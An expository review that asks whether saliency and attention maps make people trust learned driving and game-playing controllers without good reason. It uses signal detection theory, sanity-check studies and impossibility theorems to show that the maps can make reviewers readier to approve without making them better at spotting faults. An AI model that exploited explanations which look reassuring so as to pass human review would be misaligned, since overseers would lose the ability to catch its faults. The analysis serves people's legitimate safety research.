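# Do interpretability visualizations create unwarranted trust in autonomous controllers?

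## Explanation maps, trust and the detection of errors

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the input of a machine-learning system, usually a camera image. It scores each part of the input by how much the system's output changes when that part is altered, or by a related calculation, and shows high scores in warm colours. Engineers make these maps for the learned controllers of cars, drones and robots, whose inner workings they cannot read directly, and sometimes offer the maps as evidence that a controller is safe. Experiments are needed to test whether people who look at the maps get better at noticing a faulty controller or mainly grow more comfortable with it.

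An engineer reviewing a recorded test drive sees the car brake as a pedestrian steps towards a crossing, and the heat map for that moment has a bright patch over the pedestrian. The map doesn't establish that the controller braked because of the pedestrian, or that it will brake for pedestrians in general, though the engineer could easily conclude both. The brake lights of the car ahead or the painted stripes of the crossing might have caused the same braking with no pedestrian there. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually determined the output, and a map can look sensible without being very faithful. Even a perfectly faithful map describes only one moment of one drive, so it doesn't show how the controller would respond to a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk.

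Current driving research contains many such pictures. *TuringPAI* (2026), on driving models that run on a vehicle's own computer, prints maps for a daytime left turn. Both models it compares highlight the car directly ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. Papers differ considerably in how they interpret these images. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents bright areas on distant traffic lights, cyclists and pedestrians as a gain in interpretability, and attributes the model's better performance to them. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) prints similar examples, including a pedestrian and a school bus, but its caption warns that the selected cases illustrate "spatial reading patterns rather than causal contributions". This caveat is right but easy to miss, because readers form an impression from the picture before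 they read the caption.

### Learned controllers and the people who read their maps

A controller, or policy, is the function that turns sensor readings into actions such as steering or braking. A learned controller gets this function from training instead of having it written by hand. In reinforcement learning, the developer writes a reward, a formula that gives points for good outcomes and takes them away for bad ones. A training program then adjusts the controller over a very large number of runs, mostly in simulation, to earn more points. The result is a big table of numerical weights. The developer knows the reward and can watch what the controller does, but can't read the weights as rules about, for example, pedestrians.

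*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) describes three such controllers. Ten times a second, each one receives 280 items of information about a traffic scene: 5 on the car's own recent movement, 40 on the eight nearest road users, 200 points of road geometry, 25 items on traffic lights and 10 points along the planned route. It returns an acceleration and a steering command. The controllers have the same architecture and were trained on the same recordings of real traffic, and they differ only in reward. The first reward subtracts a point for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light. The second also includes a small reward for progress along the route and a small penalty for straying from it. The third also covers comfort and the speed limit, and has a penalty that grows as the time to a predicted collision falls below 1.5 seconds.

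These controllers contain an attention layer, which computes a weight for each item of input and passes on a blend of the items. An attention map is a picture of those weights. The weights add up to one, so they can be read as shares, and these shares varied widely with the reward. The route points received 7.1 percent of the attention under the simplest reward (over only three test scenarios), 33.5 percent once the reward covered route-following, and 16.4 percent under the most complete reward. Yet accuracy on the validation scenarios was nearly the same for all three, at 96.7, 97.3 and 97.4 percent.

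Benabdelouahad and colleagues recommend attention analysis as a practical check that a reward has had its intended effect in safety-critical systems, and the numbers are informative for that purpose. They leave aside whether attention explains the controller's decisions, which is what matters to someone judging safety. Other road users received 5.6 percent of the attention in the controller with the fullest reward and 4.2 percent in the one with the route-following reward, but the map doesn't show whether 5.6 percent is enough to avoid a cyclist.

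People use explanation maps to make different decisions. A developer looks for defects and can retrain the controller after finding one. A safety assessor has to accept or reject the whole system, typically based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An operator, such as a test driver or drone supervisor, may have only a second or two to take over. A passenger mostly decides whether to get in and whether to keep watching the road afterwards. A misleading map can therefore leave a defect uncorrected, lead an assessor to approve a system that should have been rejected, or cause someone to take over too late.

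### Trust, reliance and what would justify them

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's advice or leaving one's hands off the wheel. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, since an operator may trust an automatic mode and still have no time to switch it on.

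People also use AI systems they distrust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who thought poorly of AI answers but used them constantly. One called the AI "terrible at math" but turned to it at two in the morning because nobody else was awake. Eight interviews prove little about people in general, but they show that a low trust score doesn't rule out heavy use.

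People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give real cases of each. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. In the literature on AI advice, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls the corresponding errors overreliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

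Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and overtrust when it exceeds that. Two of their other concepts are useful for judging maps. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Suppose one controller misses one pedestrian in fifty and another misses one in five thousand. If maps raise people's trust in both by the same amount, resolution has not improved, even if people like the maps. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions and moments. For example, a test driver might trust the lane-keeping but not the handling of crossings, or trust both at noon but neither in low sun.

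Lee and See also divide the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A saliency map gives information about process. People often infer performance from process, as the engineer at the start does when predicting braking from a bright patch. The inference is reasonable if the map is faithful and the mechanism carries over to other situations. Otherwise, the map leads people to feel that they understand the mechanism, and therefore to trust the controller, without justification.

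Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give a condition for warranted trust that experimenters can check. On their account, to trust a system is to trust that it will keep a particular "contract", such as stopping for anyone on a crossing. The trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. In their example, a user trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the user will often be right. But the user would still trust the model if someone broke it and left the interface unchanged, so the trust is unwarranted even while the model works.

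Whether trust is warranted can be tested by measuring it, secretly making the system worse or better, and measuring it again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. A heat map could pass this test, since Jacovi and colleagues allow that seeing a system's reasoning can justify trust if the person understands the true reasoning process and it agrees with what they already have grounds to consider good reasoning. A coloured overlay that looks equally persuasive on a sound controller and a broken one fails because, like an attractive interface, it builds trust regardless of how well the controller works. For learned controllers, unwarranted trust is trust that the controller's actual ability in the situation at hand does not support.

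Trust in this sense requires exposure to risk, and an expert who inspects a controller in an office may face none. Jacovi and colleagues compare the expert to a teacher marking pupils' work. The expert's verdict can still give other people grounds for trust, so if a map wrongly reassures the expert, passengers who never saw the map may also trust the controller without good reason.

A questionnaire, the most common measurement in the field, is therefore a weak way to detect unwarranted trust, because it measures whether people trust a system but not whether the system is trustworthy. Suppose passengers who see maps rate their trust in a car at 5.5 out of 7, and passengers without maps rate it at 4.5. If the car drives well, the maps may have relieved some needless worry. If it has a defect at crossings, they have increased unwarranted trust, yet the scores are the same in both cases. Miller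 (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, uses a two-by-two table to classify trust and distrust as warranted or unwarranted, depending on whether the system is trustworthy.

Miller therefore asks for studies in which participants do a task with a measurable result, know that they can lose by misjudging the system, and are free to choose whether to rely on it. Above all, experimenters must vary how trustworthy the system is. A good explanation should lower trust in a bad system, and experimenters cannot observe this if they test only one system. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) suggests that earlier studies of explanations reached conflicting results on trust partly because some recorded ratings and others recorded behaviour, but both called it trust.

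### Separating good judgment from general suspicion

Behavioural measures also need care, because an inspector can catch every fault by rejecting everything, or avoid every false alarm by approving everything, without being able to tell good from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general readiness to say "yes". *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who monitor AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

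Let a "yes" be the judgment that a run of the controller was faulty. The hit rate is the share of faulty runs that people flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound runs that they flag by mistake. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

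The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for someone who cannot tell faulty runs from sound ones, and grows as the two become easier to tell apart. The criterion, c, measures how much suspicion a person needs before calling a run faulty. It is zero when the person leans neither way and positive when they lean towards approval.

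The distinction matters in practice because a change in criterion and a loss of sensitivity call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention quality-control inspectors in factories, who tend to find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. In most cases, the inspectors' criterion has changed but their sensitivity has not, although one might expect fatigue to reduce it.

In a hypothetical example, a team reviews 1,000 recorded runs of a controller without saliency maps, and 200 of the runs are faulty. The team then reviews a comparable set of runs with the maps.

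| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs flagged (of 200) | 120 | 80 |
| Faulty runs missed | 80 | 120 |
| Sound runs flagged (of 800) | 160 | 72 |
| Sound runs approved | 640 | 728 |
| Correct judgments (of 1,000) | 760 | 808 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| False alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Criterion, c | 0.29 | 0.80 |

Without maps, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842. Their difference, which measures sensitivity, is about 1.09, and the criterion, which is minus half their sum, is about 0.29. With maps, the values are −0.253 and −1.341, so the difference is still about 1.09 but the criterion rises to 0.80. With maps, then, the reviewers are no better at telling faulty runs from sound ones, but they are readier to approve.

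With maps, correct judgments rise from 760 to 808, but missed faults increase by half. Reporting only total accuracy would therefore make the maps look like a success. The total is misleading because sound runs outnumber faulty ones four to one, so approving more runs can raise it even when more faults are missed. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 runs without opening a file would get 800 right, more than the team without maps. At this level of sensitivity, the total peaks at a criterion of about 1.27, where the team would judge about 819 runs correctly but catch only about 47 of the 200 faults.

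The same effect could also occur in real studies of AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking with signal detection and finds that when the AI is more accurate than the person, taking more of its advice raises overall accuracy, even for people who can barely tell its good advice from its bad.

Which of the two teams did better depends on how bad each kind of error is. With the maps, there were 88 fewer false alarms but 40 more missed faults, so the maps did net harm if a missed fault is more than 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. For a car that fails to brake, the ratio is surely far higher. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the general point by treating overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. It also warns that scoring only the errors people catch rewards blanket suspicion. A study of maps therefore has to report results for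 right and wrong outputs separately. Readers can then work out sensitivity and criterion and weight the two kinds of error to suit the case, which a single accuracy figure doesn't allow.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence for faulty and for sound runs follows normal distributions of equal spread. Researchers can test that assumption with graded confidence ratings, but not with yes-or-no answers alone. Small samples are a more common problem. If a study has only five faulty runs, one lucky detection raises the hit rate by 20 percentage points, and detecting all five makes z infinite unless the analyst applies a correction. A small difference in d′ from such a study therefore deserves little weight.

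### Two hypotheses about what maps do

The optimistic hypothesis is that maps raise sensitivity (d′). A map might reveal that a controller responds to the wrong thing, such as a shadow or a roadside sign, before the fault shows in its driving. If so, people with maps should flag more faulty runs without flagging more sound ones, or flag fewer sound runs without missing more faults, and d′ should rise. In the invented example, if sensitivity rose to 1.6 and the criterion stayed the same, people would catch about 139 faults instead of 120 and raise about 110 false alarms instead of 160.

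The rival hypothesis is that maps only shift the criterion, reassuring or occasionally alarming viewers whatever the state of the controller. Hits and false alarms would then move in the same direction, d′ would not change, and trust scores would rise about as much for a broken controller as for a sound one. The worry about unwarranted trust concerns the case where both rates fall.

Displays can shift people's criterion without improving their judgment. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. A "hit" was finding a theme that was really there, so a lower criterion meant accepting a theme on thinner evidence. Compared with people who had no AI, those who received a recommendation lowered their criterion by 0.19, and those who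 also received an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were not protected from the shift, so expert reviewers may not be immune. Judging word sets is very different from judging how a car brakes, and nobody in the experiment saw a saliency map, but the results are still fairly persuasive evidence that the second hypothesis describes a real effect.

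Explanations can also make reviewers more likely to reject. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and attached accounts of how each recommendation had been checked, in varying detail. The reviewers caught nearly every error at every level of detail. As the detail increased, however, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58 percent of correct recommendations to rejecting 96 percent, while two of the five models barely changed. These reviewers were machines, and they always had the evidence against each bad recommendation in front of them, so the result does not carry over to people looking at heat maps. It does rule out assuming that a more detailed explanation must make a reviewer more trusting.

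Both hypotheses can also hold at once. Suppose maps raised the team's sensitivity from 1.09 to 1.3 and its criterion from 0.29 to 0.80. The reviewers would then be better judges of the controller, but they would catch about 88 of the 200 faults, compared with 120 without maps.

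## How the maps are made and whether they show what drives the agent

Maps can help people tell a faulty controller from a sound one only if the two controllers produce different maps. Researchers can test this without human participants by altering the controller or the scene and checking whether the map changes as it should. Most of these tests date from 2017 to 2022. They mainly concern image classifiers and agents (the reinforcement learning term for learned controllers) that play Atari video games, though a few concern driving.

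### Gradients, blurring and attention

The simplest map uses gradients. Let x be the pixel values of an image and S an output of the network, such as braking force. In the notation of Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the gradient map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each pixel's score is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel alone changed very slightly. If the output were S = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the scores would be 3 and 0.1 for every image, and the map would describe the whole controller. In a deep network, the scores differ from image to image and hold only for tiny changes.

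Tiny changes can miss the cause of an action. If a controller already brakes at full force for a pedestrian, making the pedestrian slightly fainter changes nothing, so the gradient there is near zero. A method called Integrated Gradients tries to fix this. It starts from a baseline image x̄, usually black, fades in the real image, and averages the gradients along the way:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

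Other variants change the gradient. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while working back through the network. GradCAM takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of game-playing agents hard to read. One reason they give is that a step along the gradient tends to lead to an image that the game would never display. Their alternative is to blur one small patch of the screen at a time:

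1. Make a blurred copy, A, of the current frame, I.
2. Pick a point and build a mask, M, that is highest at that point and fades towards 0 over the surrounding pixels.
3. Mix the two images pixel by pixel, as I × (1 − M) + A × M, so that only the area around the point is blurry.
4. Run the agent on the original and on the altered frame, and compare the outputs.

The comparison gives the patch its saliency score:

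S = ½‖π(original) − π(blurred)‖²

Here π stands for the raw scores the network gives the available actions, before a final step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. Suppose the scores for left, right and stay are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.4 and 0.5. The differences are 1.0, −0.4 and 0, and their squares add up to 1.16, so S is half of that, or 0.58. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map of an 80-by-80 screen takes 256 altered frames.

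S is clearly defined but easy to misread. Because the changes are squared, S doesn't show whether a patch pushed the agent towards an action or away from it. It also measures changes in scores, not actions. If blurring a patch raised all three scores by 1, S would be 1.5 even though the probabilities stayed the same. If blurring changed the two leading scores from 2.00 and 1.99 to 1.99 and 2.00, S would be only 0.0001 even though the preferred action had changed.

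Saliency maps are also harder to interpret when the agent has memory. Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95 percent of the time. Just before its winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle but not the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. They may be right, but the method blurs only the current frame, and the agent carries over information from earlier frames. An agent that had already worked out the ball's path could produce the same map. For the same reason, the map for a driving controller with memory might show little saliency on a pedestrian who has been in view for a second.

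Attention weights come from inside the network, so an attention map needs no altered images. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a steering controller around such weights and trained it to copy human drivers, using about 16 hours of road video. The network reduces each frame to a grid of 10 by 20 cells, with 64 numbers for each cell. An attention layer gives every cell i a score eᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

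αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The network then multiplies each cell's 64 numbers by the cell's weight and uses the results to predict how sharply to turn. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, since the 64 numbers may be small or matter little to the later layers. Kim and Canny expected this because, in their account, the attention layer has to pass on anything that might be relevant, such as bushes in a part of the image where road signs often appear, and the later layers identify what is there.

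Kim and Canny therefore tested whether the bright regions affected steering. Their program scatters 500 points over the map, most densely where the weights are high, and groups them into clusters. It blacks out each cluster's area in turn, measures how much worse the steering prediction becomes, and removes regions that make no real difference from the map. On the two datasets for which they give figures, 62 and 58 percent of the regions made no real difference. An engineer who looked at the unfiltered maps and assumed that every bright region influenced steering would have been wrong about most of them. The controller steered about as accurately as a similar network without attention. On one dataset, its average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 for the other network.

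The filter can make mistakes too. If the left and right lane markings each contain enough information to steer by, hiding either one changes little, so the filter could discard both. A mask of constant colour also adds edges that were not in the scene, as Greydanus and colleagues point out about grey squares, and those edges can themselves change the controller's output. Still, Kim and Canny's filtered map is based on a test of the controller's behaviour, unlike the raw attention map.

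### Testing what researchers read into the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how reinforcement learning researchers had been using saliency maps. They reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used the maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. In all 46, the researchers interpreted the bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims were supported by any further experiment.

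Many of the untested claims describe the agent as if it were a person. When saliency in a racing game moved from the other cars to the mileage board, one group wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another wrote that an agent saw a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could prove that claim wrong. The tested claims were more concrete. Researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent went past without eating it. Nobody had tested the other 43 claims, so the survey doesn't show how many were false.

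Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims themselves by changing the game's state, for example by moving an object, and letting the game draw the new picture. The maps are made by blurring pixels, which changes the picture but not the game's state. This often produces an image that the game could not, and a network's response to such an image may reveal little about how it normally plays. In a driving simulator, their method would mean removing a pedestrian from the scene instead of blurring the pedestrian's pixels. The pedestrian's shadow would then disappear too, and the car ahead could drive on without braking.

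Changing the state also needs care, because it can alter more than the experimenter intended. For instance, moving the player changes its distance from everything else. Atrey and colleagues looked for changes that preserved the concept in question, such as reflecting a scene or shifting part of it sideways. They studied agents trained on two games, using gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

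The first game was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often open a tunnel so that the ball gets behind the wall and scores many points. The tunnel can be very bright on the map, and people often take this to mean that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the agent responded to tunnels wherever they were, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. The agent may well aim at tunnels in some positions, but the bright patch in the original frame is poor evidence that it has learned to do so in general.

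The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. On the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent was using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. All four changed how many points the agent earned, mostly because it died early, and the erratic scores clearly made it play worse. Yet the saliency of the displayed score changed over time in almost the same way as in normal play. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.041 and 0.274, which means that one accounted for less than 8 percent of the variation in the other.

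The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score display. That dependence is strange, and a developer who noticed the highlighted score would have had good reason to investigate. But the maps didn't show how the agent used the score, and the score's saliency looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so someone who watched only that would have had no warning of the failures.

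The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they get closer to the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies nearer or farther away. The object-masking maps showed no consistent relationship in ordinary play, and after the enemies were moved, the correlations were all between −0.063 and 0.039. In the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when close during ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters set the distances, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. A person watching the game would have noticed a real pattern, but distance apparently did not cause it.

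Atrey and colleagues studied only two games and one kind of agent, and they say their choice of agent was arbitrary. They conclude that saliency maps are a good source of hypotheses, but that those hypotheses still need to be tested. That seems right, and it applies even more to driving, where there are many more correlated objects than in a maze with five enemies.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

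Some maps fail a more basic test. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones.

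Gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed substantially when layers were randomised, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. Someone debugging a controller with either of the last two methods could see nearly the same picture before and after a total failure.

With Integrated Gradients, the numerical ranking of the pixels, with positive and negative scores kept apart, lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But a person could still make out the shape of the bird in the photograph after several more blocks of layers had been randomized, so someone judging the maps by eye could miss the change. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes the same conflict for some methods, where a numerical measure showed the change but the pictures looked very similar.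 By its count, only two of the methods fully passed.

The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by x − x̄, the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the image shows through whatever the gradients are. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, so a pedestrian's black coat could be dark on the map even if the controller responded strongly to it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no training or model, and found that some looked strikingly similar. A crisp outline of a cyclist may therefore come from the photograph rather than from anything the controller has learned about cyclists.

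Failing the randomisation test rules a method out for debugging. Passing it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, not that it identifies the causes of an action. Researchers still confuse the two. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to an image classifier designed to be interpretable, finds that the maps change a great deal when the weights are random, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, because a map that highlighted the wrong regions could change just as much.

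### The dispute over attention

Attention weights raise a separate problem, which researchers first debated for text models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different sets of weights could lead to equivalent predictions. They argued that the original weights can hardly be the reason for a model's answer if it would give the same answer with its attention on other words.

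Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model and not just the weights. They proposed four tests:

- replacing the learned weights with uniform ones, to see whether attention matters for the task at all
- training the model several times from different random starts, to see how much the weights vary anyway
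- fixing the weights in place and using them in a simpler model, to see whether they carry useful information
- training a whole new model to make similar predictions with different attention.

They could still find alternative weights that gave similar predictions, but these did badly when transferred to the simpler model. The learned weights therefore contained something that the alternatives lacked.

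The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace give good reasons not to treat attention weights as the unique explanation of an output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter show that this doesn't make the weights useless. Neither result establishes that the bright patch on a driving controller's attention map caused it to brake. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the debate unlikely to end soon. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care, but notes that attention on plainly incorrect parts of the data can help diagnose a problem. Developers of a controller have less need to settle the general question, since they can test the region, as Kim and Canny did.

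### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that one popular family of methods can't be relied on for questions a safety engineer would ask, such as whether changing a certain input would change the output. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs using a rule from game theory. These methods are complete, meaning that the scores they give the inputs add up to the difference between the current output and the average output on the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

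For example, suppose a controller's braking depends only on the brightness of one patch, which is 0 at the baseline and 0.8 now. Two versions of the controller brake with force 0 at the baseline and 0.5 now. In the first, braking is still rising at brightness 0.8, so a slightly brighter patch would mean harder braking. In the second, braking peaks at brightness 0.6 and is falling at 0.8, so a slightly brighter patch would mean weaker braking. Completeness requires the score to be 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in both cases. The score correctly compares the current input with the baseline, but an engineer can't tell from it what a small change in brightness would do.

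The main theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any two ways the output might depend on an input near its current value, a rich enough class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, contains a model of each kind with exactly the same score. Any rule for reading the scores must then treat the two models alike. The hit rate a reader can guarantee is therefore no higher than the false alarm rate the reader risks, which is no better than guessing.

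This is a worst-case result, and training might in practice produce only models for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that possibility on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, another local method, sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing. The image tests are weaker evidence about what an engineer could learn from a map, because they scored single pixels and people read maps by the patch.

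The theorems don't apply to blur scores or attention weights, because neither adds up in the required way, but that doesn't prove those maps work. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient correctly detects whether an output is sensitive to an input, provided the change is small enough. That helps little when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, because many pixels change by a large amount at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that standard attribution fails even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, but also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of inputs together. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs.

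### Following saliency through training

More recent work has begun to combine maps with tests of this kind. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed their method in response to the criticisms by Atrey and colleagues and by Adebayo and colleagues. "Attention" in their title means saliency, not the weights of an attention layer. They label the objects in a game, add up the saliency within each object, and average over 50 inputs. This gives each object, such as the ball, paddle, bricks or score, a share of the saliency, which they recompute throughout training. The inputs stay the same, so any change in the shares must come from the network's weights and not from edges in the picture.

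The Breakout comparison covered four training algorithms, with ten agents for each. Early in training, saliency shifted away from the bricks and towards the ball and paddle in all the agents, before their scores improved. By the end, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN had about 60 percent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 percent for agents trained with A2C and PPO. This difference did not show in the final scores, since QR-DQN agents scored about 400 points, much like the A2C and PPO agents.

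Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which affected a similar number of pixels, harmed none of them. Three other ways of making the maps also showed the difference in saliency. This is the best evidence so far that saliency can reveal a weakness that performance figures don't show, since a developer who saw the 60 percent figure would have known what to test.

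Other experiments by Beylier and colleagues support the same conclusion, some more strongly than others. In a version of Pong with a second ball that was worth nothing, agents kept some saliency on the useless ball and kept hitting it in trials where they could reach only one of the two. In a simulated button-pressing task, agents gave little saliency to the buttons, and the researchers suspected that the agents had memorised the positions. Agents trained with moving buttons gave them more saliency. This result fits that explanation, but it comes from comparing agents with different training, so it is less direct evidence than changing the bricks for an agent already trained.

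An important limitation of the method for driving is that someone has to decide in advance which objects to label, and relations such as distance and speed are hard to label at all. Whether a car needs to brake depends largely on how quickly the gap to a pedestrian is closing, and a table of shares for "pedestrian", "road" and "sky" doesn't include that information.

### Training a controller to produce sensible maps

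If a controller's maps are hard to read, a developer can train it to produce better ones. This is where plausibility, which is how reasonable a map looks to a person, comes apart from faithfulness. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, trained a simulated car to imitate an expert driver, and added a second goal to the training:

total loss = λ₁ × (error in steering and acceleration) + λ₂ × (mismatch between attention and mask)

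The mask marks vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within a set distance. Training penalises the network whenever the attention in its last attention layer differs from the mask. Porres and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10.

The penalty improved the driving, especially when data were scarce. With 14 hours of training data, the share of routes completed in an unfamiliar town rose from 41 to 79 percent. With 55 hours, it rose only from 70 to 73 percent, but the infraction score, on which 1 means no infractions, improved from 0.51 to 0.70. These gains suggest that the penalty changed what the network computes, not only how its maps look.

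The maps also became much easier to read, but the penalty trained the model to produce such maps. Attention on a pedestrian now partly reflects training to attend to pedestrians. It need not mean that the pedestrian determines the braking, because three earlier attention layers have mixed information from different parts of the image before it reaches the displayed layer. Porres and colleagues measured driving performance and printed example maps, but they did not measure whether the highlighted regions determined the car's actions.

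A map's readability may have little to do with how the controller behaves. In one example from Porres and colleagues, a pedestrian approaches and both the ordinary controller and the guided one correctly brake. The guided controller's map clearly picks out the relevant objects, but the ordinary controller's map is unintelligible. The researchers remark that the ordinary controller's maps are far from readable even when it drives perfectly. An assessor who went by the maps would trust only the guided controller, although both did the same thing in this scene.

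Attention that follows no human template can also mislead. *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated car whose attention layer learned only from steering errors. The layer divides the image into 48 overlapping boxes and weights each one, and the car steers by the weighted sum of their contents. The car completed 84 percent of its test drives, compared with 69 percent for a version without attention. Cultrera and colleagues present the weights as showing what guides the predictions, and their examples look sensible. For a right turn, the boxes with the most weight are on the right.

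Their evidence also consists of driving results and example maps. The design allows a dark box to influence the steering, because the network calculates every weight from the contents of all 48 boxes together. A cyclist in a box with almost no weight could change the weights of the other boxes, and so the steering, without appearing bright on the map.

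## Experiments in which people get right and wrong AI advice with explanations

A map could pass all these tests and still leave people no better at spotting errors. Most of what researchers know about how people respond to explanations comes from experiments on AI advice. Participants judge a series of cases, such as photographs of moles, and see an AI system's answer to each. The experimenters know the correct answers and choose the cases so that the AI is wrong about a fixed share of them. They randomly assign participants to see the AI's answer either alone or with an explanation, so a clear difference between the groups can't be due to, say, more careful people having asked for explanations.

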